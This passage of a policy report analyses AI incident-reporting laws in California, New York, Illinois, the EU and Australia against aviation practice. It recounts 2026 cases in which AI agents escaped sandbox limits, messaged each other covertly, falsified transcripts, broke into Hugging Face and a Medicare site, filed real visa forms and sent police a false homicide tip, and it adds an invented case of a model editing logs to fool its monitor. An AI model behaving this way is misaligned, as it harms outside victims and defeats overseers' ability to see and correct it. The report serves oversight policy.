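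Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, does. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show compliance another way. The deadlines in the Code's safety chapter normally run from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident.

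| What happened | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

After the initial report, the developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports should explain the chain of events and, as far as the developer knows it, the root cause. A developer that had signed the Code would have five days to tell the AI Office about the stolen weights in the earlier example, even if it never had to tell California.

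The Code also requires model reports, which are much closer to the reporting of findings. When a signatory releases a covered model, it normally gives the AI Office a report with the results of its risk assessments, a description of its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has grounds to believe that those reasons no longer hold. Ortega's proposed national security case is similar, but he would give developers 24 hours to report anything that weakened one of its claims.

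Of the duties in the four laws, the model report is the strongest for getting test results to officials before harm occurs. But it depends on the developer placing the model on the European market. Officials may never receive a report on a model that a company uses only in-house or abandons after an alarming test.

These duties are separate from Article 73 of the AI Act, though people often confuse them. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants or as a safety component in a medical device. According to Mondaq's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, providers have between two and 15 days to report serious incidents to national authorities. The guidance also covers indirect harm, so a provider must report it if, for example, a system misreads a medical test and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment.

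The EU has postponed the high-risk rules since Mondaq's 2025 summary, which gives August 2026 as the start date. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amending law had moved the rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 73 therefore has little to apply to before December 2027. Even then, it will bind a company that trains frontier models only if the company also provides a high-risk system.

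### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's four triggers almost word for word, so neither state would require developers to report the stolen weights or the agent in the hospital network. They differ from California mainly in their deadlines and the powers of the bodies that receive the reports.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The law does not specify which moment counts if they are weeks apart. If the earlier one counts, a developer cannot delay the deadline by investigating slowly, as a manufacturer can under the FAA's rule 21.3.

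Illinois removed this uncertainty. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that left the state Senate, the 72 hours start only from a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. If engineers found altered logs on a Monday morning that clearly pointed to such an incident, the report would be due on Thursday morning, even if managers did not formally confirm the incident for two weeks.

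New York has created an office inside its financial regulator to receive the reports, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). To operate a frontier model in the state, large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. This requirement is much weaker than a licence, because the statement only has to list the company's names, offices, owners and contacts. But the state can use the statements to identify which companies should be reporting, and the fees give the office income that does not depend on a developer's goodwill.

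The office can also widen what developers must report without new legislation. The RAISE Act lets it make rules and consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. New York could use this power to ask for a root cause or a repair plan, which SB 53 doesn't require. It is less certain whether the office could add new triggers, such as the theft of model weights that causes no injury.

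Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature cut the law's maximum penalties by nine-tenths before it took effect. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The law firm also notes that the RAISE Act has no equivalent of California's protections for employees who report problems.

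New York was still preparing to implement its RAISE Act at the end of 2026. The state had opened a portal for developers to register by 1 January, and its attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September, although staff from the financial regulator were already working on the law.

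The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will administer the state's frontier AI safety law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Senate's version has developers send incident reports to the attorney general as well. Supporters of confidential reporting would dislike this because developers would be describing their mistakes to the state's chief lawyer.

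Illinois also requires each large developer, starting in 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make the auditor read these materials on site and take no copies. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that under the enacted law, the developer then sends a redacted version of the audit report to the agency and the attorney general. A private auditor whom the developer selects and pays may therefore see more than the state does.

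In the Senate's version, the audit checks whether the developer has followed its safety framework, published its transparency reports and sent its quarterly summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section, outside the audit's formal scope. An auditor may come across an unreported incident while checking how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, but the law does not require the auditor to look for one.

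### Demands and proposals without legal force

In October 2026 the leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Stan reports that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The demand does not appear to rest on any reporting statute. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. The White House accord that several AI companies signed in September is voluntary, as Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes. President Biden's 2023 order on test results did rely on a statute, the Defense Production Act. There is no general federal reporting law, but a developer that ignored the October warning might still lose the administration's favour or a government contract.

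The task force may still produce something more definite. When it adopted its charter at the October meeting, it started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, the vice chair, is responsible for building a system through which AI developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The system would cover more than any of the three state laws, none of which requires developers to report a jailbreak just because it succeeded. But developers would choose what to send unless a statute or some other legal authority required them to report.

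Congress could provide that authority, and Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is one proposal to do so. Tam describes several bipartisan bills that together would require independent audits, incident reports and pre-release evaluations, and provide ways to shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November.

Anthropic has written its own federal bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and would themselves have to report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. The policy framework on which Anthropic based the bill would cover only developers that build very large models and have either annual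 AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

The evaluators' duty is the most useful idea in the draft because it would give the government a second source that had seen the model. An evaluator who found a serious danger would have to report it, whatever the developer decided. But the phrase "imminent enumerated risk" suggests a high threshold, which 31 lies in 1,000 runs of a deception test would probably not meet.

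The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, risk disclosure and outside evaluation. Developers would have fewer overlapping rules to follow, but the quarterly summaries that California already receives could end unless the federal law included a similar requirement. The Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk on the scale of SB 53's catastrophic risks. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

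Australia has gone further by announcing a compulsory scheme, but it has not yet enacted one. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks. It had ordered the review after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics site. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents. By accepting it, the government committed only to considering such a duty, with no start date.

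Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further on the same day, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). He promised an AI law that would create a regulator and allow large fines. Developers would have to report serious incidents quickly and let outside experts test their systems. The review separately asks the government to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

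The Medicare case also shows why a law should name a recipient for reports. OpenAI notified the Australian government through a public mailbox on 10 September. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, passed the notification to the national cyber security centre five days later. A named recipient with staff on duty could have avoided most of that delay, though not the 12 weeks between the breach and OpenAI's message.

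In November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released a plan that would extend disclosure rules to loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*. The plan also aims to make outside audits accurate enough to be useful. It is not law, and until California changes SB 53, developers will have to report an escape that hurts nobody only if it meets the deception trigger. Ziosi also concludes that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and that how it sorts reports will shape its management of AI risks for years.

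### Who else must report, and what the recipient must do

In aviation, a pilot, a mechanic, an airline and a manufacturer may all have to report parts of the same problem. The four AI laws require only the developer to report. They do not require a report from a company that finds another firm's agent in its network, or from a cloud provider that logged the agent's activity.

The three American states let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Officials must review developers' reports, but only "may" review the public's. A victim's report could still help by giving the state a reason to ask why the developer did not report the incident. But public reports will not expose a deception or a failed safeguard that only the developer's staff have seen.

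Employees could fill some of that gap. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about certain serious dangers and violations. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to any employee who uses it and share the disclosures with its directors every quarter. Connecticut has a narrower law with similar aims, according to Tam. But these laws give employees a right to report without requiring them to, so an engineer who fears for her career can lawfully say nothing. By contrast, EU aviation law requires pilots and mechanics to report.

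The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems come closest to aviation's practice of having several parties report. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a business or public body that uses such a system and identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and then the national authority. A hospital using a diagnostic tool would have its own duty to report, much as an airline does. The Act has no matching duty for those who use a frontier model in other ways.

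The agencies that receive AI reports have few obligations. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report, but SB 53 does not require it to investigate, check the developer's account, warn other developers or confirm that anyone has fixed the problem. New York's office has the same basic duty. In aviation, by contrast, a European authority must enter an airline's report in a shared database within 30 days. In the United States, the FAA can respond to one manufacturer's defect with an order that binds every operator of the aircraft.

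California, New York and Illinois must each publish or pass on some information, starting in 2027 at the earliest. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report goes to the legislature and the governor, with the information anonymised and combined. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois' is due by January 2029, two years after its law takes effect.

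An incident that California reviews in January 2027 might therefore not appear in an annual report until January 2028. The United crew's near miss came six weeks before the TWA crash on the same approach, so an annual report would probably have been too late to help. The states can forward an urgent report sooner, but their laws do not require them to warn the rest of the industry.

EU officials can do more. If a model poses a serious and substantiated systemic risk, the Commission can require its provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This resembles an airworthiness directive, but it applies to one provider's model and does not automatically require other developers to check theirs. Once Article 73 applies, a national authority will have to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report on a high-risk system, and it will have to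 inform the Commission. Article 55 sets no comparable deadline for the AI Office.

### Whether a public institute sees the reports

None of the four laws automatically sends a developer's report to a public research institute. SB 53 lets California forward incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, which includes CAISI, after strongly considering the risks to security and trade secrets. The list of what the state may forward does not include the regular summaries about internal use, which only state staff with a specific need to know may see. CAISI is therefore least likely to receive these summaries, which are the reports closest to internal safety findings.

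New York is more flexible. Its office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and the documents stay exempt from public records requests once shared. Anthropic's federal bill might make sharing easier still, because CAISI is part of NIST, which is already within the Commerce Department. The UK AI Security Institute has no equivalent route and would still depend on developers or on an American agency willing to share.

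Australia's AI Safety Institute may get a larger role. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that new models should be tested independently and that the institute would do it, according to Stanciuc. Under the review, the institute is to work out what capacity it needs for research and evaluation. Testing the models would help it understand incident reports, but the government has not yet decided whether the institute will receive them.

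New York has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, a public university, with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. Developers must publish those frameworks, but to check them against what happened inside a company, the centre would need the confidential incident reports and summaries. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT decide whether to share them.

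## What should trigger a report: the incidents of 2026 as a test

The law's trigger determines what developers must report, and an office can share only what it receives. California, New York and Illinois mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. One advantage is that few people will dispute whether someone died or whether damage passed a billion dollars. Such events are also rare enough for a small office to study each one, and developers don't have to tell the state about every odd thing their agents do. Critics answer that a report written after the harm can help prevent only later harm. Three cases from 2026 test both views, because in each of them AI agents acted on outsiders' systems without permission and, as far as anyone knows, nobody was hurt.

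### Hugging Face, July 2026

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents in these runs were not supposed to use the internet or communicate with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the earliest known breach of these limits to 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal server. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. A team at OpenAI saw both kinds of behaviour in late May.

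By 4 July the agents were using the server so heavily that it stopped working, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its staff closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the server, which also erased the agents' messages. The people leading this work did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had noticed some of it in May. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet with a new message board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for ways to pass the test.

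Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that it had detected it earlier that week and that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible. The company had also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but did not know whose system it was.

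OpenAI didn't know either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it had already done so, and realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

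### The Medicare portal, June 2026

An OpenAI agent assigned to collect public health data got into three Australian government websites in June. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which compiles other outlets' reports, says the agent obtained private files of general Medicare data as well as publicly available information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it did not obtain personal information and called the breach minor but unacceptable.

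OpenAI did not detect the access until August and did not tell the government until 10 September, about a week after Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, puts the notice 84 days after the breach, which would date the breach to 18 June.

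### The visa applications and the police tip, October 2026

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It identified three intrusions into outside organisations the next day and notified those organisations on 27 July. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic later widened the search to milder cases, in which models had used real websites in ways the company had not intended, and published those on 9 October.

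Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one group of cases in which an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form instead. Anthropic did not name the agency, but Hoefer identifies it as the State Department, which said it had received 20 incomplete visa applications and processed none of them.

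Press accounts disagree about when the model filed the 20 visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that 19 were filed in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates the 19 to August 2026. Hoefer's phrase "across May and August" fits the Greek account better but doesn't settle the conflict. The State Department heard from Anthropic on 8 October, and the longest delay between filing and notification differs by a year between the two accounts.

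The police tip came from another test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip, claiming to recall someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in or share personal information, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

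A spam filter stopped the tip before investigators saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

| Case | Event | Developer's stated detection | Notice to the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
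| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July; link confirmed 20 July | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | About 18 June | August | 10 September |
| Police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Visa applications | May 2026, and August of 2025 or 2026 | Late September | 8 October |

### What the existing triggers catch

GovAI reports that California officials placed the Hugging Face breach below the state's threshold, without giving their reasons. The wording of SB 53 suggests that they had little choice on three of its four triggers, which require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The breach is not known to have caused any of these.

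The deception trigger is harder to rule out. Greenblatt and his colleagues found that the agents had falsified some of their transcripts. The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception would not clearly apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. But the trigger covers only deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. Still, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", which a stricter official could have read as an admission of increased risk.

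The timing would have made that reading difficult to apply. OpenAI would have had to decide by 4 August, fifteen days after 20 July, whether its agents had deceived it. The outside researchers didn't publish their findings, the best evidence on the question, until 26 August.

The European test is easier to meet. Serious harm to property can count as a serious incident under the AI Act, and the Code of Practice sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. An attack that spread across another company's production systems plausibly fits one or both. The EU's duties apply only to models on the European market, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype. But OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, also took part. GovAI does not say why or when OpenAI notified the EU, so the company may simply have been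 cautious. It could not yet have been fined, because the Commission's power to punish providers began only in August.

The other two cases probably fall outside both laws. Nobody was injured, the Australian files contained no personal information, and neither case involved lasting damage to infrastructure. The EU's duty also may well not apply to the intrusion in Canberra or the form in Philadelphia, because neither had an effect in Europe.

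Making crime the trigger for a report wouldn't help much. HeadTopics reports that the Medicare agent broke no current Australian law, and that federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give police a false report, but the offence applies to "a person", as Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out.

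Another approach is to make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, as a federal bill described by CNA would do. CNA does not name the sponsor, who called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", but the description fits Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act. This trigger would probably catch the Hugging Face agents, and could have caught them in May, when they were already using forbidden channels inside OpenAI. It would be less certain to catch harmful mistakes, such as the visa applications or the police tip. Those models were not obviously hiding from anyone. One had lost its practice form, and the other seems to have been producing example text.

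### An invented case: deception inside the laboratory

All three real cases reached the public partly because they involved outsiders. The following case is invented, and involves none.

Suppose that on 2 March a developer gives an unreleased model 1,000 ordinary coding tasks on a sealed network. In 12 of them, the model edits its activity log so that the monitoring software shows it working on the code while it searches for the program that will score it. Nothing leaves the laboratory, but on 9 March a researcher notices that the log doesn't match what the model did. Her team repeats the runs and on 23 March confirms that the model, not a fault in the logging software, caused the mismatch.

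SB 53 might require a report, because the model deceived its developer and nobody had designed the tasks to provoke deception. The company could still argue that searching for a scoring program has little to do with catastrophe. If its researchers had built the test to find out whether the model would deceive them, the same 12 runs would be exempt. Exempting such tests avoids discouraging them, but it also excludes many of the findings that officials would most like to have from reporting.

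In Europe, the developer would have no serious incident to report, though officials might learn of the result from a model report if the developer later released the model there. The bill CNA describes would seem to clearly cover the result, since the model tried to evade oversight. Until Congress passes such a bill, the developer may have no federal duty to tell anyone.

Even a developer that wanted to report might find only some of the cases. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise the problem. The 12 runs in the example are those in which the model left a visible mismatch, so a report should give 12 as a minimum, as NASA does with the number of reports it receives from pilots.

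### When the clock should start

Aviation's 72-hour reporting limit starts when someone becomes aware of an occurrence. A crew whose ailerons jam notices at once, so the deadline falls about three days after the event. AI incidents can go unnoticed for months, so whether a company's report is late can depend on whether the limit starts at the incident or at its discovery.

| Case | From the event | From detection | From confirmation |
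|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day from the July alert; at least 50 from the May sightings | Same day |
| Medicare portal | 84 days | 10 to 40 days | No date given |
| Police tip | 81 days | 9 days | No separate date given |
| Visa applications | 38 to 433 days, depending on the application and the year | Roughly 8 to 18 days | No separate date given |

These are delays in telling the affected party, which in aviation is not quite the same as telling the authority. But in the Medicare portal and police tip cases, the affected party was a public body.

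If the 72 hours started with the event, every company would miss the deadline. OpenAI's deadline for the Hugging Face breach would have passed on 14 July, five days before the company's own alert. A penalty for missing such a deadline would give companies a reason to watch their agents more closely, but it could also discourage reporting. A developer that discovered an incident after 60 days would have to admit missing the deadline in order to report it, and might say nothing if nobody outside had noticed.

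If the reporting clock starts at detection, response times varied widely. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of its alert but took at least ten days to tell Australia. Anthropic took nine days to tell the police, three times aviation's limit. It did better with the July intrusions, notifying the victims three days after it identified them. California's SB 53 sets a 15-day limit, so if the law had covered the police tip, Anthropic would have had until 13 October to report it.

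But a company can dispute when it detected something. On the dates in OpenAI's own account, the company was prompt if detection means the alert of 19 July, but about seven weeks late if it means the team's observations in late May. Under the chemical reporting rules, an employee's knowledge would count as the company's if the employee could understand its significance, so an investigator would need to ask whether the May team could have understood what it saw.

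The Office of Rep. Casar has already asked Anthropic a similar question. In a follow-up letter, the office asks whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner, Irregular, saw unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the logs. According to the letter, Anthropic did not address the question when the office first asked it in August. Without the logs, outsiders cannot check the date of detection that a developer reports.

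The date of confirmation is even easier to shift. Suppose Anthropic had found the tip on 28 September and spent a week checking the transcript before formally confirming it on 5 October. Its notice of 7 October would have met a 72-hour deadline that started at confirmation, but the police would have learned of the tip no earlier. In the invented case, New York's 72 hours would end on 12 March if they started when the researcher had reason to believe her model had deceived the company, and on 26 March if they started when her team was sure. Companies need time to rule out a broken logger, but they can do that after sending a short first notice, just as airlines report a defect before their mechanics have found the cause.

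The White House's task force told developers to disclose incidents "immediately", but its officials did not say from what moment. PJ Media noted that they also named no penalties.

Detection is probably the best starting point for a penalty, provided the law counts what staff knew or should have known. But most of the delay came before detection. Of the 81 days before the Philadelphia police heard about the tip, 72 passed before Anthropic noticed it. For the Medicare portal, detection took between 44 and 74 of the 84 days. Only better monitoring can shorten that period, so a law that borrowed aviation's 72-hour deadline would also need to say how developers must monitor their agents and how often someone must read the logs. Each report could state the event date and the detection date separately, which would let an institute see which companies are slow to notice incidents.

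### Whether the federal definitions close the gap

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA covers more kinds of event than any of the laws. It counts a significant breach of the operator's limits by an agent acting on its own as a control incident, even if there is no harm or victim. Those limits can be "explicit or implicit", as National Law Review explains. This matters for the police tip because nobody had told the model not to submit forms, but Anthropic can hardly have meant it to send invented evidence to a murder inquiry. The guidance also lists unauthorised communication with outside parties as an example.

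| Case | SB 53 | EU duty to report serious incidents | Bill that CNA describes | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | OpenAI notified | Probably | Control incident |
| Medicare portal | No | Probably not | Unclear | Probably a control incident |
| Visa applications and police tip | No | Probably not | Probably not | Control incidents, if "significant" |
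| Invented deception case | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Control incident, if "significant" |

The near-miss definition would have added an earlier warning of the Hugging Face break-in. The note an agent left on 12 May would have qualified as at least a near miss, because it carried a foreseeable risk of something worse. OpenAI arguably had a control incident by 26 May, when an agent reached the internet without permission, more than six weeks before the break-in.

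An airline would call the police tip a near miss because a spam filter prevented any harm. Under the federal definition, it was a full incident if it was significant at all, because the model had already gone beyond its task. This makes the federal test easier to apply at the time, since a developer can see that its agent has crossed a limit without working out how much damage followed.

The word "uninstructed" causes more trouble because it excludes actions that an attacker directed. The Mitiga co-founder in TechRadar objects that this leaves out some of the harm. A victim whose records an agent has copied will care little whether the agent acted on its own or obeyed a command hidden in a web page. The exclusion can also delay reports. When a developer finds that its agent has emailed files to a stranger, it may need days to learn whether someone planted the instruction. If the duty to report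 depends on the answer, the reporting period in effect starts only once the developer has confirmed the cause. A compulsory rule would work better if the visible event triggered the report and the company explained the cause later.

The guidance is voluntary, and National Law Review's summary of its ten practices mentions no deadline for sharing control incidents with the government. It recommends that developers notify the organisations whose systems an agent compromised, including any the agent used only to reach its final target, and that voluntary reports focus on the unsanctioned actions and the reasons for them. Such reports would be useful to a public research institute. But a company with an embarrassing result like the one in the invented case could lawfully keep it to itself. California could accept a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal one were at least as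 strict, which would be hard to argue for a standard without a deadline.

NIST may fill in some of this later. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to examine what AI incident reports need to contain, and is considering separate guidance for cybersecurity incidents and for harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from its May workshop, distinguishes formal notification of a qualifying incident from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge. A law could use the same division. Developers would have to file a report within days if an agent entered someone else's system. They would send near misses and test results to an institute on a regular schedule, and the most alarming ones sooner.

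### What evidence would settle the dispute

People who want reports before harm occurs assume that early signs predict later incidents, and the Hugging Face case gives some support for this. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment and contacted one another without permission. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the breach. OpenAI could have counted these unsolved tasks before the test began, and they made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

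However, OpenAI studied a run that ended badly, with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the breach. The same signs might be common in runs that ended without trouble. Suppose an institute reviewed 100 past training runs and found a sharp rise in probing in 20 of them. If agents later escaped their limits in eight of those 20 and in only four of the other 80, the rates would be 40% and 5%, and a report of the rise would be useful. If the figures were two of 20 and eight of 80, the rate would be 10% in both groups, and the rise would not help predict escapes. Developers already hold the records an institute would need for this comparison.

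The Mitiga co-founder counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and thinks the true number is above 80. Even 80 over four months would be about five a week, which a small institute could read. That weakens the fear that requiring reports even when no harm occurred would overwhelm officials, at least for events in which an agent crossed a clear boundary. Nobody has a comparable count of near misses.

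An early report is also useful only if it changes what the developer does. OpenAI knew on 5 July that it had a security problem, closed the routes it had found, and lost control of the agents again within three days. An institute that heard about the May sightings might have told OpenAI to stop the tests until it understood the sightings, or might have accepted the same incomplete repair. Past cases in which an outside warning changed a developer's plans would be better evidence for early reporting than any count of incidents.

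New York could start collecting the missing data soonest, because its new office can consider further reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. It could ask developers for monthly counts of near misses by type of failure during 2027, then check how many of the year's serious incidents followed a rise in near misses of the same type at the same company. If most did, California's decision to wait for harm would be difficult to defend, but if hardly any did, the case for near-miss reports would be much weaker. Neither result would resolve the complaint of the Philadelphia police about a false tip that harmed nobody, because statistics can't settle whether a public body is entitled to know that an AI model has lied to it.

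## Whether duties or protections produce more reports

Even when a law clearly defines what must be reported, someone at the developer still has to decide to report a false police tip or an altered log. Advocates of the aviation model expect penalties for not reporting to persuade that person, while supporters of confidential reporting rely on a promise of protection. Both can cite systems that collect enormous numbers of reports, but it is hard to tell whether the duty or the protection produced them, because countries have seldom changed one without changing the other.

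### Denmark's reform of 2001

Danish pilots and air traffic controllers used to report few of their mistakes. A report could lead to prosecution, and journalists could obtain it under the country's freedom-of-information law. In 2000 the head of the controllers' association described these obstacles on national television, and a parliamentary committee asked the association to explain its case.

The law that followed in 2001 combined a duty to report with immunity. Aviation staff must report incidents, and the state can fine those who don't. Anyone who reports within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined for what the report contains, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. The law also punishes officials who breach confidentiality.

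*A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, a forum of airlines, unions and regulators, gives the results for Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. Naviair received 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year, including 20 in the first 24 hours. Reports of two aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow, the most serious kind, rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

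Total reports rose about 65-fold, while reports of dangerously close aircraft roughly tripled. Most of the new reports described smaller problems that people had previously not bothered, or had been afraid, to report. But the tripling is perhaps more important, because controllers had evidently been withholding reports of serious events too.

The figures can't show how much of the increase came from the threat of a fine and how much from immunity, because Denmark introduced both at once. Naviair's managers also wrote to every controller to explain the system and promise their support, which may have helped. There was no comparison group, and the figures come from one company with a few hundred controllers in a small country. Denmark's experience does show that a legal duty to report doesn't have to deter people from reporting if it comes with immunity.

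### Why more reports need not mean more danger

Reports to NASA's confidential scheme for pilots, ASRS, have grown almost as much, though over a longer period, from about 400 a month in its early years to around 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. The death rate on US airlines fell steeply over the same decades, so the roughly 20-fold rise in reports is a poor measure of danger.

Several changes raised the number of reports without any pilot making more mistakes. There were more flights, pilots could file online instead of by post, and more of them learned that a report could save their licence. Airlines' own reporting programmes also began sending copies to NASA electronically, so a pilot who reported to the airline could file with ASRS at the same time. The count can also include reports of the same event from two pilots.

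A second source of data can show whether reports are rising because people are more willing to make them or because more is going wrong. Suppose an airline's flight recorders show 200 badly flown approaches in one year, of which pilots report 20. The next year the recorders show 180, and pilots report 90. Reports have more than quadrupled although flying has become slightly safer, because pilots now report half of these approaches instead of a tenth.

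An AI institute would need a similar check before it ranked developers by the number of incidents they report. Reviewers could search a random sample of agent logs for unauthorised actions, then compare what they found with what the developer reported. Otherwise, the company with the best monitoring could easily look the most dangerous because it detected and reported more incidents.

### What drug and device companies report

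American drug safety figures seem at first to show that a duty produces more reports. The FDA's database of side effects has recently received around two million reports a year, well over nine in ten of them from manufacturers, which must by law pass on the side effects they hear about. Doctors and patients can report directly to the FDA, but for most drugs they don't have to.

Yet a manufacturer usually learns of a side effect because a doctor or patient chose to report it. The company's duty is to forward that information to the FDA. The manufacturers' share therefore shows who delivered the reports, but is weak evidence of how many side effects people noticed and never mentioned.

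Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that tried to measure how many side effects go unreported. Researchers in these studies looked for side effects more thoroughly than usual, for example by going through patients' records, and compared their findings with the reports authorities had received. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

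If the median applied to a drug with 100 side effects, the regulator would learn of six, even if the manufacturer forwarded every report it received. A duty on the company can't reveal the other 94 unless the people who notice them report them.

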